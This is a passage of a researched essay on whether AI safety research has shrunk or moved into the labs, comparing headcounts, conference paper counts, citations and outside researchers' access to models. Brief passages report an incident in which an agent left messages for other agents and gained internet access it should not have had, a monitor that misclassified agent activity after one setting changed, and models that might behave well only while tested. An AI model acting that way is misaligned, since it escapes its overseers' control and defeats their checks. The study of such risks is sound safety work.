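When a lab dissolves a team, the members usually get new managers and may continue with the same projects, whereas researchers at a nonprofit that closes need new jobs. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of both Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and nobody appears to have lost a job when it divided up the Preparedness work. The end of a team is therefore weak evidence that a lab is doing less safety research. Kokotajlo's estimate is better evidence, because it is about people who had left the company.

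Reassignment can still change what people work on. A team that works only on controlling future, smarter systems can spend two years on a problem that no current product has. Once its members work alongside the people preparing the next release, that release will tend to take up more of their time. Altman and Brockman's May 2024 plan suggested a shift of this kind, as does DeepMind's closer work with the Gemini developers. A lab's total safety work can therefore grow while its long-term alignment research shrinks.

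Embedding also makes the total much harder to count. Suppose a lab has a safety team of 40, and 200 engineers elsewhere each spend a tenth of their time on safeguards. The lab could truthfully say it has 40 safety staff, 60 full-time equivalents, or 240 people working on safety. If it disbands the team and spreads the 40 across its product groups, an outsider counting teams will find none, although the lab does as much safety work as before. Larsen and Lifland could survey the field in 2022 partly because most of the people they wanted to count belonged to a recognisable group. The same method would now miss much of Google's safety work.

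It is harder to tell whether safety staff can still say no to the teams they are embedded in. TNW sets out the argument for embedding them. Warnings sent to a central risk team may go no further, because the people who write the assessments don't build the models. Engineers who assess cyber risk while building the system can act on what they find. But no single group now sees all the risks together, and it is less clear who should be held responsible if a dangerous model gets through.

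The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for each view. By late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and gaining internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume. Someone close to the models had noticed the problem, as supporters of embedding would hope, but the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. That supports Chen's complaint about coordination, but it also supports having a central team to put such reports together.

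OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. This showed that OpenAI could exercise restraint under its new structure, but the decision came within weeks of a very public failure, when caution was unusually easy to justify. A better test would be how the company responds to a warning just before an important launch, without a recent scandal.

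A safety team's power depends more on who controls its budget and who can overrule it than on whether it is a separate team. Superalignment had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of compute, but executives outside the team could still turn down its requests. Its history suggests that critics of the 2026 merger put too much weight on separation. The Future of Life Institute criticised two of the three labs over executives' power to overrule safety decisions. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' consent.

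## Counting the researchers: did technical work shrink or move?

Independent technical safety research has almost certainly grown since 2022, but it is much harder to say whether research at the labs has grown faster. Estimates of the labs' share of safety researchers in 2025 and 2026 range from 15% to 42%, mainly because people disagree about which of a lab's employees do safety research.

The best figures come from Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the field's size twice. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated about 300 FTE in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work, which is mostly governance. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), his estimates were about 600 and 500. By these figures, the technical workforce roughly doubled in three years, but its share of the field fell from 75% to about 55%.

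### How McAleese counted

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so he left out subjects such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed the organisations doing such work and estimated how many full-time researchers each had. He used staff pages, LinkedIn, information from people who worked there and, for OpenAI and DeepMind, the number of different authors on their safety publications. He added 80 people for independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. His total was 277, with a 95% range of 99 to 558. Most other estimates from that year were between 100 and 300.

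For the 2025 count, he used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to search for organisations, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. He called the numbers "an intuitive guess" and gave no ranges.

Readers soon found mistakes. McAleese had listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30, and the total for active organisations dropped from 620 to 604. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed.

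The same researcher pointed out a larger problem, which McAleese accepted. The list covers people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar work elsewhere. It also has only one Chinese technical group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten FTEs. Concordia AI, which follows safety research in China, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The groups behind this research are mostly at universities and very likely include more than ten people.

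Some entries are probably too high. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI account for 48 of the listed FTEs, though they exist largely to train, house or support other researchers. But the omissions probably matter more. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen from the first count to the second, and suggested that the 2025 total might likewise be 50 to 100% too low. That would put the true number between about 900 and 1,200.

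McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change in his model. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its present size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company had just started. His growth curve for earlier years is therefore not much use, and the two lists of organisations are better evidence.

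### Where the growth came from

Thirty of the groups on the 2025 list date from 2023 or later. They have 243 FTEs, equal to about three-quarters of the increase since 2022. More than half of the 243 work at four organisations: Britain's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), the interpretability company Goodfire (29) and Apollo Research (19), which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

The field lost far less to closures. McAleese marks three groups as closed, all in 2024, with 25 FTEs in total: MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with ten each, and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University with five. MIRI didn't really close, though. It reappears on the non-technical list with five people and a founding date of 2024, so its closure on the technical list reflects its turn to policy.

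Matching the two lists organisation by organisation shows how much of the apparent growth is real.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 55 | 85 |
| Independent groups on both lists | 112 | 138 |
| Groups closed or no longer listed by 2025 | 30 | 0 |
| Individuals and students outside the listed groups | 80 | not counted |
| Groups from 2022 or earlier, listed only in 2025 | not counted | 143 |
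| Groups founded in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

(The last group is five smaller than the 243 above because the 2025 list dates a Prague group, ACS, to 2023, although McAleese had already counted it in 2022.)

The 143 FTEs at older groups are a reason not to take the doubling literally. They include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 12 in David Bau's interpretability group, both of which McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier but did not list in his first count. Some of these people may have been among the 80 individuals in 2022, but most of the 143 seem to reflect better coverage rather than growth.

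One way to correct for this is to estimate the 2022 total from the 2025 list, counting only the organisations that already existed in 2022. At their 2025 sizes, those organisations had 386 FTEs, so the rise to 604 would be 56%. This probably understates the growth, since many of the groups were smaller in 2022. The true increase is likely between 56% and a doubling.

The independent groups on both lists hardly grew at all. Their total rose by 26, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30, accounts for the whole increase. Given the confusion over its entry, that is not a number to lean on. The other thirteen groups had 108 FTEs in 2022 and 108 in 2025. David Krueger's group doubled, and so did MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI appears to have shrunk from 25 to 10 and the Center for AI Safety from 10 to 5. (If the Berkeley researcher's figure of 18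 is right, the thirteen grew slightly.)

This may be why many people think independent research stalled. Someone who followed only the organisations they knew in 2022 would have seen two well-known ones stop doing technical work and most of the others stay about the same size. The growth was at organisations founded later.

A new organisation does not always mean new people, though. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, and Apollo Research was co-founded by Marius Hobbhahn, whom McAleese counted in 2022 as a student outside any listed group. Both organisations would look entirely new in a list sorted by founding date. But METR and Apollo together now have 50 FTEs, and the Alignment Research Center had only two in McAleese's first count, so nearly all of those 50 must have come from somewhere else.

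### Governance grew faster, mostly without taking technical researchers

The estimate that governance work grew fivefold is even less reliable than the estimate that technical work doubled. Of the 489 FTEs on the 2025 non-technical list, 128 are at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first count, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Another 50 work at the European AI Office, a regulator. McAleese also counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

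Projecting the 2025 lists back to 2022 at constant size, as above, puts technical work at only 57% of the field in 2022, with little change afterwards. This is an extreme case because it assumes that no organisation grew. A fairer comparison uses only the organisations that McAleese listed in both years. The twelve non-technical ones grew from 76 FTEs to 166, while the seventeen technical ones, including labs, grew from 167 to 223. Governance did grow faster, but the drop from 75% to 55% probably exaggerates how much the balance changed.

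Very little of this growth seems to have come from technical groups switching wholly or partly to non-technical work. MIRI's five non-technical staff are one case. The Center for AI Safety may be another, since it went from ten technical FTEs to five and gained five on the non-technical list, under advocacy. Together, these would account for ten of the roughly 400 people added to the non-technical total. Individual researchers may also have left technical groups for policy jobs, but the lists would not show this if the groups replaced them.

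### The labs' share: 15% or 42%

McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs in 2025, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together, the four labs account for 90 of the 604, or 15%.

Several readers thought this was too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, within the team's own 2024 range of 30 to 50. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at what the companies published. He said he could be underestimating labs that were growing quickly. He also placed all of Anthropic's 40 in the interpretability category, although the company has separate alignment and safeguards teams.

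The columnist Parmy Olson reported a far higher number in March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. She did not disclose how she counted them or which jobs qualified as safety. Even the total deserves some caution because it comes from a secondary source.

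Replacing McAleese's figure of 85 FTEs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 raises the total on McAleese's list from 604 to 892. The labs, including Meta with five, then account for 378 FTEs, or 42% of the total, up from 15%.

The six months between the two counts cannot explain a difference this large. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI, where Mentat gives about 200 safety staff and McAleese gives 15.

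Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave the same figure of about 200 when he testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He also listed the teams involved, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Some, such as the alignment team, do the work McAleese was trying to count. Others build guardrails, run evaluations, carry out investigations, or write the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. McAleese's count of 15 is close to the 16 or so people that Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune were still working on AGI safety in August 2024. OpenAI quite possibly has about 200 people in safety jobs but only a few dozen, or fewer, who do alignment research in the narrow sense.

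If OpenAI accounts for 200 of Olson's 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, compared with 70 on McAleese's list. This gap is much smaller, and McAleese's narrower definition and the labs' growth might explain it. xAI hardly affects the total. It had just "two or three" people working on safety as of January 2026, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in a letter described by the advocacy group Encode.

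The 42% is also too high because it uses a broad definition of safety for the labs and a narrow one for everyone else. A broad count of independent researchers would include people who build defences against misuse at companies other than frontier labs, and many of the academics McAleese missed. Nobody has made such a count. If the reader who thought the list was 50 to 100% too low was right about the independent part of it, there would be between 771 and 1,028 independent researchers instead of 514, and the 378 people at the labs would be 27 to 33% of the total.

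So the labs' share of all technical safety researchers was probably between 15% and 42%, less than a majority. Even if McAleese counted everyone outside the labs, the labs would have needed more than 514 technical safety researchers to hold a majority, and Olson's broad count is well below that. The labs may have come closer since March 2026, particularly because OpenAI moved more staff into safety that summer.

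### Did the labs' share rise after 2022?

McAleese's first count, from 2022, provides a baseline for comparing the labs' share over time. He counted 20 researchers each at DeepMind and OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, for a total of 55 out of 277, or 20%. Larsen and Lifland's survey from the same year implies a little over a third, partly because it counts Anthropic's whole technical staff.

| Count | Labs | Whole field | Lab share |
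|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | 55 | 277 | 20% |
| Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | 85–90 | 225–250 | a little over a third |
| McAleese, 2025 | 90 | 604 | 15% |
| McAleese with Olson's lab figure, 2025–26 | 378 | 892 | 42% |

The labs' share of safety researchers can appear to rise or fall depending on which estimate is chosen for each date. It doubles from McAleese's 20% to the 42% with Olson's figure, but falls by more than half from Larsen and Lifland's survey to McAleese's 2025 list. Both comparisons are misleading because the estimates define a safety researcher differently.

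The estimated fall from 20% to 15% is the best comparison available, since McAleese made both counts and had similar work in mind, but it is weak evidence that the labs' share actually shrank. His 2022 estimates ranged from 5 to 60 people at DeepMind and from 5 to 40 at Anthropic. If the labs had had 129 researchers in 2025 instead of 90, their share would have stayed at 20%, and DeepMind alone could account for up to half of those 39 additional researchers.

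The 80 individuals and students complicate this comparison because the 2025 list has no matching row. Excluding them, the labs' share in 2022 would have been 28%, and the labs would have needed about 200 researchers in 2025 to keep it. The gap between 200 and the 2025 count is harder to dismiss as a counting error, though an error that large is still possible given what Kolter and Olson report. On the narrow definition, the labs' share more likely stayed level or fell than rose sharply. On a broad definition it may well have risen, because the labs have hired so many people to make products safe, but there is no broad count for 2022 to compare with Olson's.

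### Shrinking, being outgrown and moving

An absolute decline in independent technical research is the easiest possibility to test, and the evidence against it is strong. McAleese's independent total rose from 222 in 2022 to 514 in 2025. Without the 143 FTEs at older groups that he missed in 2022, the 2025 total is still 371, even though the 2022 figure includes 80 individuals and students, a category absent from the later count. For there to have been a decline, most of the new organisations would have to be far smaller than McAleese estimated. The largest are fairly easy to check, and METR, for example, lists 25 technical staff, not far below his estimate of 31.

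Not every kind of independent work grew. McAleese put ten people at MIRI under "agent foundations", the mathematical theory that MIRI used to specialise in. The three groups that remain in that category in 2025 have eight FTEs: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal.

Governance work has grown faster than technical safety research. It is unclear whether the labs' own safety teams have too, for the reasons above. Research on making AI more capable may also be growing faster. One of McAleese's readers put its growth at 30 to 40% a year, while McAleese's curve for technical safety rises by 21% a year. Over three years, a field would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 at the first rate and about 1.8 at the second.

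Headcounts are very weak evidence of whether the same people moved. If 40 researchers leave nonprofits for the labs and the nonprofits replace them with 40 new graduates, the labs' total rises by 40 and the nonprofits' total stays the same, just as if the labs had hired the graduates themselves. Telling these cases apart requires individual researchers' career histories.

Headcounts can mislead because researchers are not interchangeable. In 2022 McAleese counted each author's posts over six months on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish their work. The counts roughly followed Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with X posts is C/X^n, where C is the number with a single post. The best fit for n was 2.3, so with 80 people writing one post, about 16 would write two and six would write three. The most prolific author by far was John Wentworth, an independent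 researcher. Posts are a crude measure of progress, but if good research is spread nearly as unevenly, losing a few people to the labs could set independent research back even as its headcount grows.

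## Counting the papers: who publishes safety research

Papers are easier to count than people because they have dates and author lists. Authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear on at most about a tenth of the AI safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences. But these companies' papers are cited far more than those from universities, so published safety research looks much more concentrated in the labs when measured by citations than by number of papers.

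### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 up to ICML 2026. These three conferences accept between 20 and 30% of submissions. The compilers used a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. "AI safety" here means work on misalignment and the dangers of frontier models. The compilers also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics and scored how central safety was to each paper.

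The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS is the largest of the three and takes place at the end of the year, so the final number for 2026 should be well above 999.

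Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same trend at ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the sharpest rise again between 2023 and 2024. The agreement between the two counts is slightly weaker evidence because both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety. However, Silva checked samples with a second model from a different family, which agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all.

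A different definition changes the numbers much more. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, tries to capture "everything in the ballpark" of AI safety, including security and related concerns. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count includes 215 up to the end of 2023. Much of that gap comes from ETO's far larger pool of journals, preprints and conferences, but some comes from the broader definition. ETO also warns that its classifier lets in false positives.

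### Two ways to credit a paper

To find out who produced or supported the conference papers, the compilers searched the papers' full text for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked at the front page and the acknowledgements, and a language model then checked whether each name was an author's employer, a supporter or a passing mention.

They credited the papers in two ways. The first credits each paper to the organisation that seems to have led the work, which puts the mentorship programme MATS first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The second credits a paper to every organisation with at least one author on it, which gives Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

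The first method is somewhat unfair to companies. It credits a company only for papers led by its own authors, but credits a training programme even for papers that mention it only in the acknowledgements. The compilers admit that their classifier was lax with non-commercial organisations and credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. The second method overstates companies' contributions, because a paper with one DeepMind author and nine from universities counts as much for DeepMind as a paper written entirely by its staff.

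Suppose a MATS fellow spends three months on a project with a mentor from DeepMind. The mentor suggests the problem, the fellow does most of the work, and both are listed as authors. The first method would probably count the paper under MATS, while the second would add it to DeepMind's total. Both methods are reasonable, and much safety research is now done through collaborations like this.

The labs account for a small share of the papers even under the counting method that favours them. Their three figures add up to 232 of the 2,328 papers, about 10%, and the real number is lower if some papers have authors from two labs. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of all affiliations, which could add about 25 papers.

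### What the conference papers say about concentration

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier labs now produce most technical safety research, at least among conference papers. They also make it very unlikely that published work outside the labs has shrunk. Even if all 232 of the labs' papers had appeared in 2025, 512 papers from that year would have no lab author, more than ten times the 48 papers published in total in 2022.

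Most of the growth did not come from the nonprofits either. From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers with a known connection to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, which includes the labs, grew from 5 to 150. The number without one grew from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures cover only the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve. The share with a connection fell from 56% to 16%, though nine papers are too few for the 2019 percentage to mean much.

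So the typical author of a safety paper at these conferences now has no visible tie to a lab or safety nonprofit, and is most likely at a university. These authors are largely the academics McAleese's headcount missed. Some may have come to the subject only because language models came to dominate machine learning. A doctoral student who would have studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 can study attacks on chatbots today, and the paper will count as AI safety.

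The conference figures don't show whether the labs' share has risen since 2022. The totals of 107, 74 and 51 combine eight years of papers, and so few of those papers date from before 2023 that the early years hardly affect the totals.

### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities strong in AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a check with a language model, to narrow the collection to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that also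 includes bias, privacy and policy.

The universities had 795 of these papers and the companies 383. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities had 438 papers and the companies 255, or 37% of the total. Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, published more safety papers than any of the six universities.

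The 37% is the companies' share of what eleven institutions published, not their share of the field. Adding every other university in the world would lower it a lot. The 37% also includes Microsoft and Meta, which the 10% figure for the conferences does not.

Citations are far more lopsided than paper counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received many more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did. The gap can also be large in generative AI as a whole.

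| | Papers, split by author | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |

Together, the five companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers and received 60% of the citations. Even after Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited.

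A single paper can greatly change these totals. The data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised the total for all of OpenAI's generative AI papers, 17,709 citations, by nearly three-quarters. The paper described the human-feedback training used for ChatGPT, and presumably many people who cite it want to build a better chatbot and have no particular interest in safety.

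Company research is also cited more in AI generally. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Among those published between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers that named no funder. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than they cited other work. Some of the labs' lead in safety citations probably reflects this general advantage, which could come from better research, more compute, famous names or all of these.

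ETO's broad count, which covers 2019 to 2024, shows a similar pattern. Carnegie Mellon has the most safety articles, with 646, and Google has 363. But Google's articles average about 200 citations and Carnegie Mellon's about 90. A third of Google's articles are among the most cited, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most safety articles. That list includes Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts and appliances, and ends with Baidu, which has 76.

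For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students at Columbia University assembled 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that they thought practitioners would regard as the canon, drawing partly on expert reading lists. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers on the list. But universities dominated the top of a ranking of how well connected institutions were through co-authorship.

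That list is small and reflects its sources, which included the forum LessWrong and the reading list of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One reader pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and suggested adding them all. The students acknowledged that fellows at such programmes may give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

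### Safety's share of the labs' own publications

Another approach is to measure the share of a lab's publications that is about safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications page. Finke gave the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety was above 50%, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

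The share of papers on safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke concluded that this reputation is based mostly on what Anthropic published around 2023.

Readers pointed out a serious problem with that conclusion, which was that Finke had not included the separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. The downward trend may therefore show only that Anthropic's safety researchers had moved their posts there while its main site carried more product news. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

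The comparison with DeepMind has a different flaw. Another reader noted that DeepMind does and readily publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share even if its safety work hasn't changed. The same reader thought what matters is the fraction of the labs' work on frontier language models that is about safety, and that public sources can't show this because the labs publish so little of their other work on those models. Finke had expected the labs to publish successful results within about six months, but the reader replied that frontier labs rarely share research that would help improve their best models.

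This secrecy makes the labs look more devoted to safety than they are. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capabilities projects. Three-quarters of its publications would be about safety, although safety was only a fifth of its work. Finke describes the result as an accurate measurement with a "dubious" connection to the thing of interest. The trends are too weak to rank the companies by, and they don't measure the labs' share of all safety research.

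### What counts of publications miss

The labs publish a lot of safety research outside of papers, so a count of papers misses it. OpenAI, for example, releases system cards with its new models to describe how it tested them. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, these cards now run to about 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. Conferences do not accept system cards, and Strauss and colleagues deliberately left them out.

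Counting everything a lab releases also gives equal weight to different kinds of work and can include the same study twice. Arb Research lists 13 outputs from OpenAI in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic. Anthropic's include research papers, a software tool for auditing models and a list of recommended research topics. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment appears once as a paper and again as the blog post about it.

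Other work never appears in public, because labs keep some results private, partly for competitive reasons, and put much of their safety work straight into products. Arb Research estimates that improving models' behaviour by adjusting their training takes up more than 500 FTE "in some sense", mostly in the companies' own training teams. If that is roughly right, the labs employ several times as many people on this kind of work as one would guess from their conference papers. Many of those people are also making the product better to use, and may not think of themselves as safety researchers.

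Counting conference papers also understates the work of nonprofits. METR publishes much of its work as reports, and many alignment researchers write mainly for the Alignment Forum. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, is a major topic at Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the labs also work on it. Yet only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about it. Silva found that control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together made up 28 of 2,182 safety papers. Conference papers are therefore a poor guide to some of the work that the labs and specialist nonprofits consider most urgent.

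Papers also differ widely in effort. OpenAI's emergent misalignment study took a team with access to the internals of GPT-4o. A paper that reports a new way to trick a small open-weight model into answering harmful questions may take one student a couple of months. Both add one to the total. The people who compiled the conference count wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk but gave up, because language models were bad at judging it and people sometimes disagreed.

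### Papers and citations compared

The companies' share rises as the measure moves from everything published towards the work that gets the most attention.

| What is counted | Whose share | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles, broad definition, 2019–2024 | Google | about 0.6% |
| The most cited of those articles | Google | about 2% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Three frontier labs | about 10% at most |
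| Safety and reliability papers from eleven institutions | Five companies | 37% |
| Citations of generative AI papers from the same institutions | Five companies | 60% |

(ETO credits American authors with 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. The same method gives about 5,500 highly cited ones.)

The rows have different denominators, so the jump from 10% to 37% mostly reflects the choice of institutions. Comparisons within a single source are more reliable. Google's share of ETO's most cited articles is more than three times its share of all ETO's articles, and the companies' share of generative AI citations is twice their share of generative AI papers.

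Paper counts are the better evidence of whether research outside the labs has shrunk, and they show that it has grown strongly. Citations are more relevant to who influences the field, since one paper that changes what other researchers do matters more than a hundred that nobody reads. By citations, the labs are clearly ahead of any single university. But influential work is not necessarily original, and Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine and apply.

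Citation totals also favour older papers. A paper from 2022 had three years to collect citations before Strauss and colleagues finished their count, while one from early 2025 had a few weeks. The labs' lead therefore comes largely from older work, including research from before ChatGPT, and is weak evidence that influence has shifted towards them since its release.

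## What outside researchers need from the labs: compute, model access and cooperation

Companies' papers may attract so many citations partly because their authors can run experiments that nobody else can. Lab researchers have more compute, and they can look inside models that most outsiders can only query. People elsewhere can rent some compute and download open-weight models. They need a company's permission for anything more, and the company can usually withdraw it.

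### Levels of model access

Most outsiders can only send a model prompts and read its answers. They can measure, for example, how often a model lies to a user or falls for a particular trick, but they can't rule out hidden bad behaviour, because nobody can try every prompt. If a model sabotaged one task in every 100,000, a researcher who ran 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing no sabotage. Apollo Research adds that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could behave well until the test was over.

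Companies can make prompting more informative without revealing a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways, including showing testers the raw chain of thought, switching off the safety filters and providing a helpful-only version. If the ordinary model refuses to write malware, a tester can use the helpful-only version to find out whether the model is able to write it.

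Fine-tuning through a company's interface gives researchers more access. The researcher uploads training examples and then questions the altered model, which stays on the company's servers. Betley and colleagues needed only this kind of access to show emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They could not look inside GPT-4o for the cause, so it was OpenAI's own team that found the "toxic persona" feature. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. A researcher can use these to calculate the chance of a particular rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

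Researchers with access to a model's weights and activations can do interpretability research, such as training a probe to recognise lying or altering the model's internal state to see whether it starts to misbehave. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that prompting misses. But the finished weights don't show which stage of training, or which data, produced a behaviour.

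To find that out, researchers need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Shah and Farquhar describe work of this kind at Google DeepMind, where staff traced how different parts of Gemini's later training affect its safety. Apollo Research wants independent assessors to examine training runs for signs that a model is learning to scheme, and to publish only their conclusion to protect the developer's secrets. Even complete training records don't show what happens once a company starts using the model, such as whether its staff give agents too many permissions or ignore alarms.

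During a three-week test at Anthropic, METR's employee found that changing one software setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to check it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

Records alone limit what outside researchers can investigate. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and could study what the agents had written and done. But they could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun the task with different instructions to see what had caused the behaviour.

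These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked from least to most, and researchers don't agree on names for them. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs and system settings without the weights, which is what a business has when it runs another company's model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all of the weights but none of the logs.

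Outside testers also need enough time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025 and that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in 2026. A week is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design a new one to follow up a surprising result.

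### What open-weight models can and cannot replace

Anyone can study the weights and activations of an open-weight model without asking permission. A researcher can remove the model's safety training, or plant a backdoor and see whether a detection method finds it. Other people can repeat the experiment years later because the model stays the same, whereas a company can at any time change or retire a model it offers only through an interface. The labs also contribute to this work. DeepMind, for instance, released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its own Gemma 3 models.

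How far these models trail the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is six to seven months for hacking and about seven for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because public test questions can leak into training data.

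All of these figures compare released models. The labs also use stronger models internally, and the lag behind those must be longer.

For many questions, it hardly matters if open-weight models trail closed ones by well under a year. If a method for detecting backdoors works on four different open-weight models, it has a reasonable chance of working on a closed one. The lag matters more when a behaviour appears only in the strongest models. Studying an open-weight model also cannot settle whether a particular closed model is deceptive, how the lab's training affected it, or whether the lab's monitors would catch a misbehaving agent. Developers who release weights usually keep their training data and checkpoints private, so it is often hard to trace a behaviour's origin.

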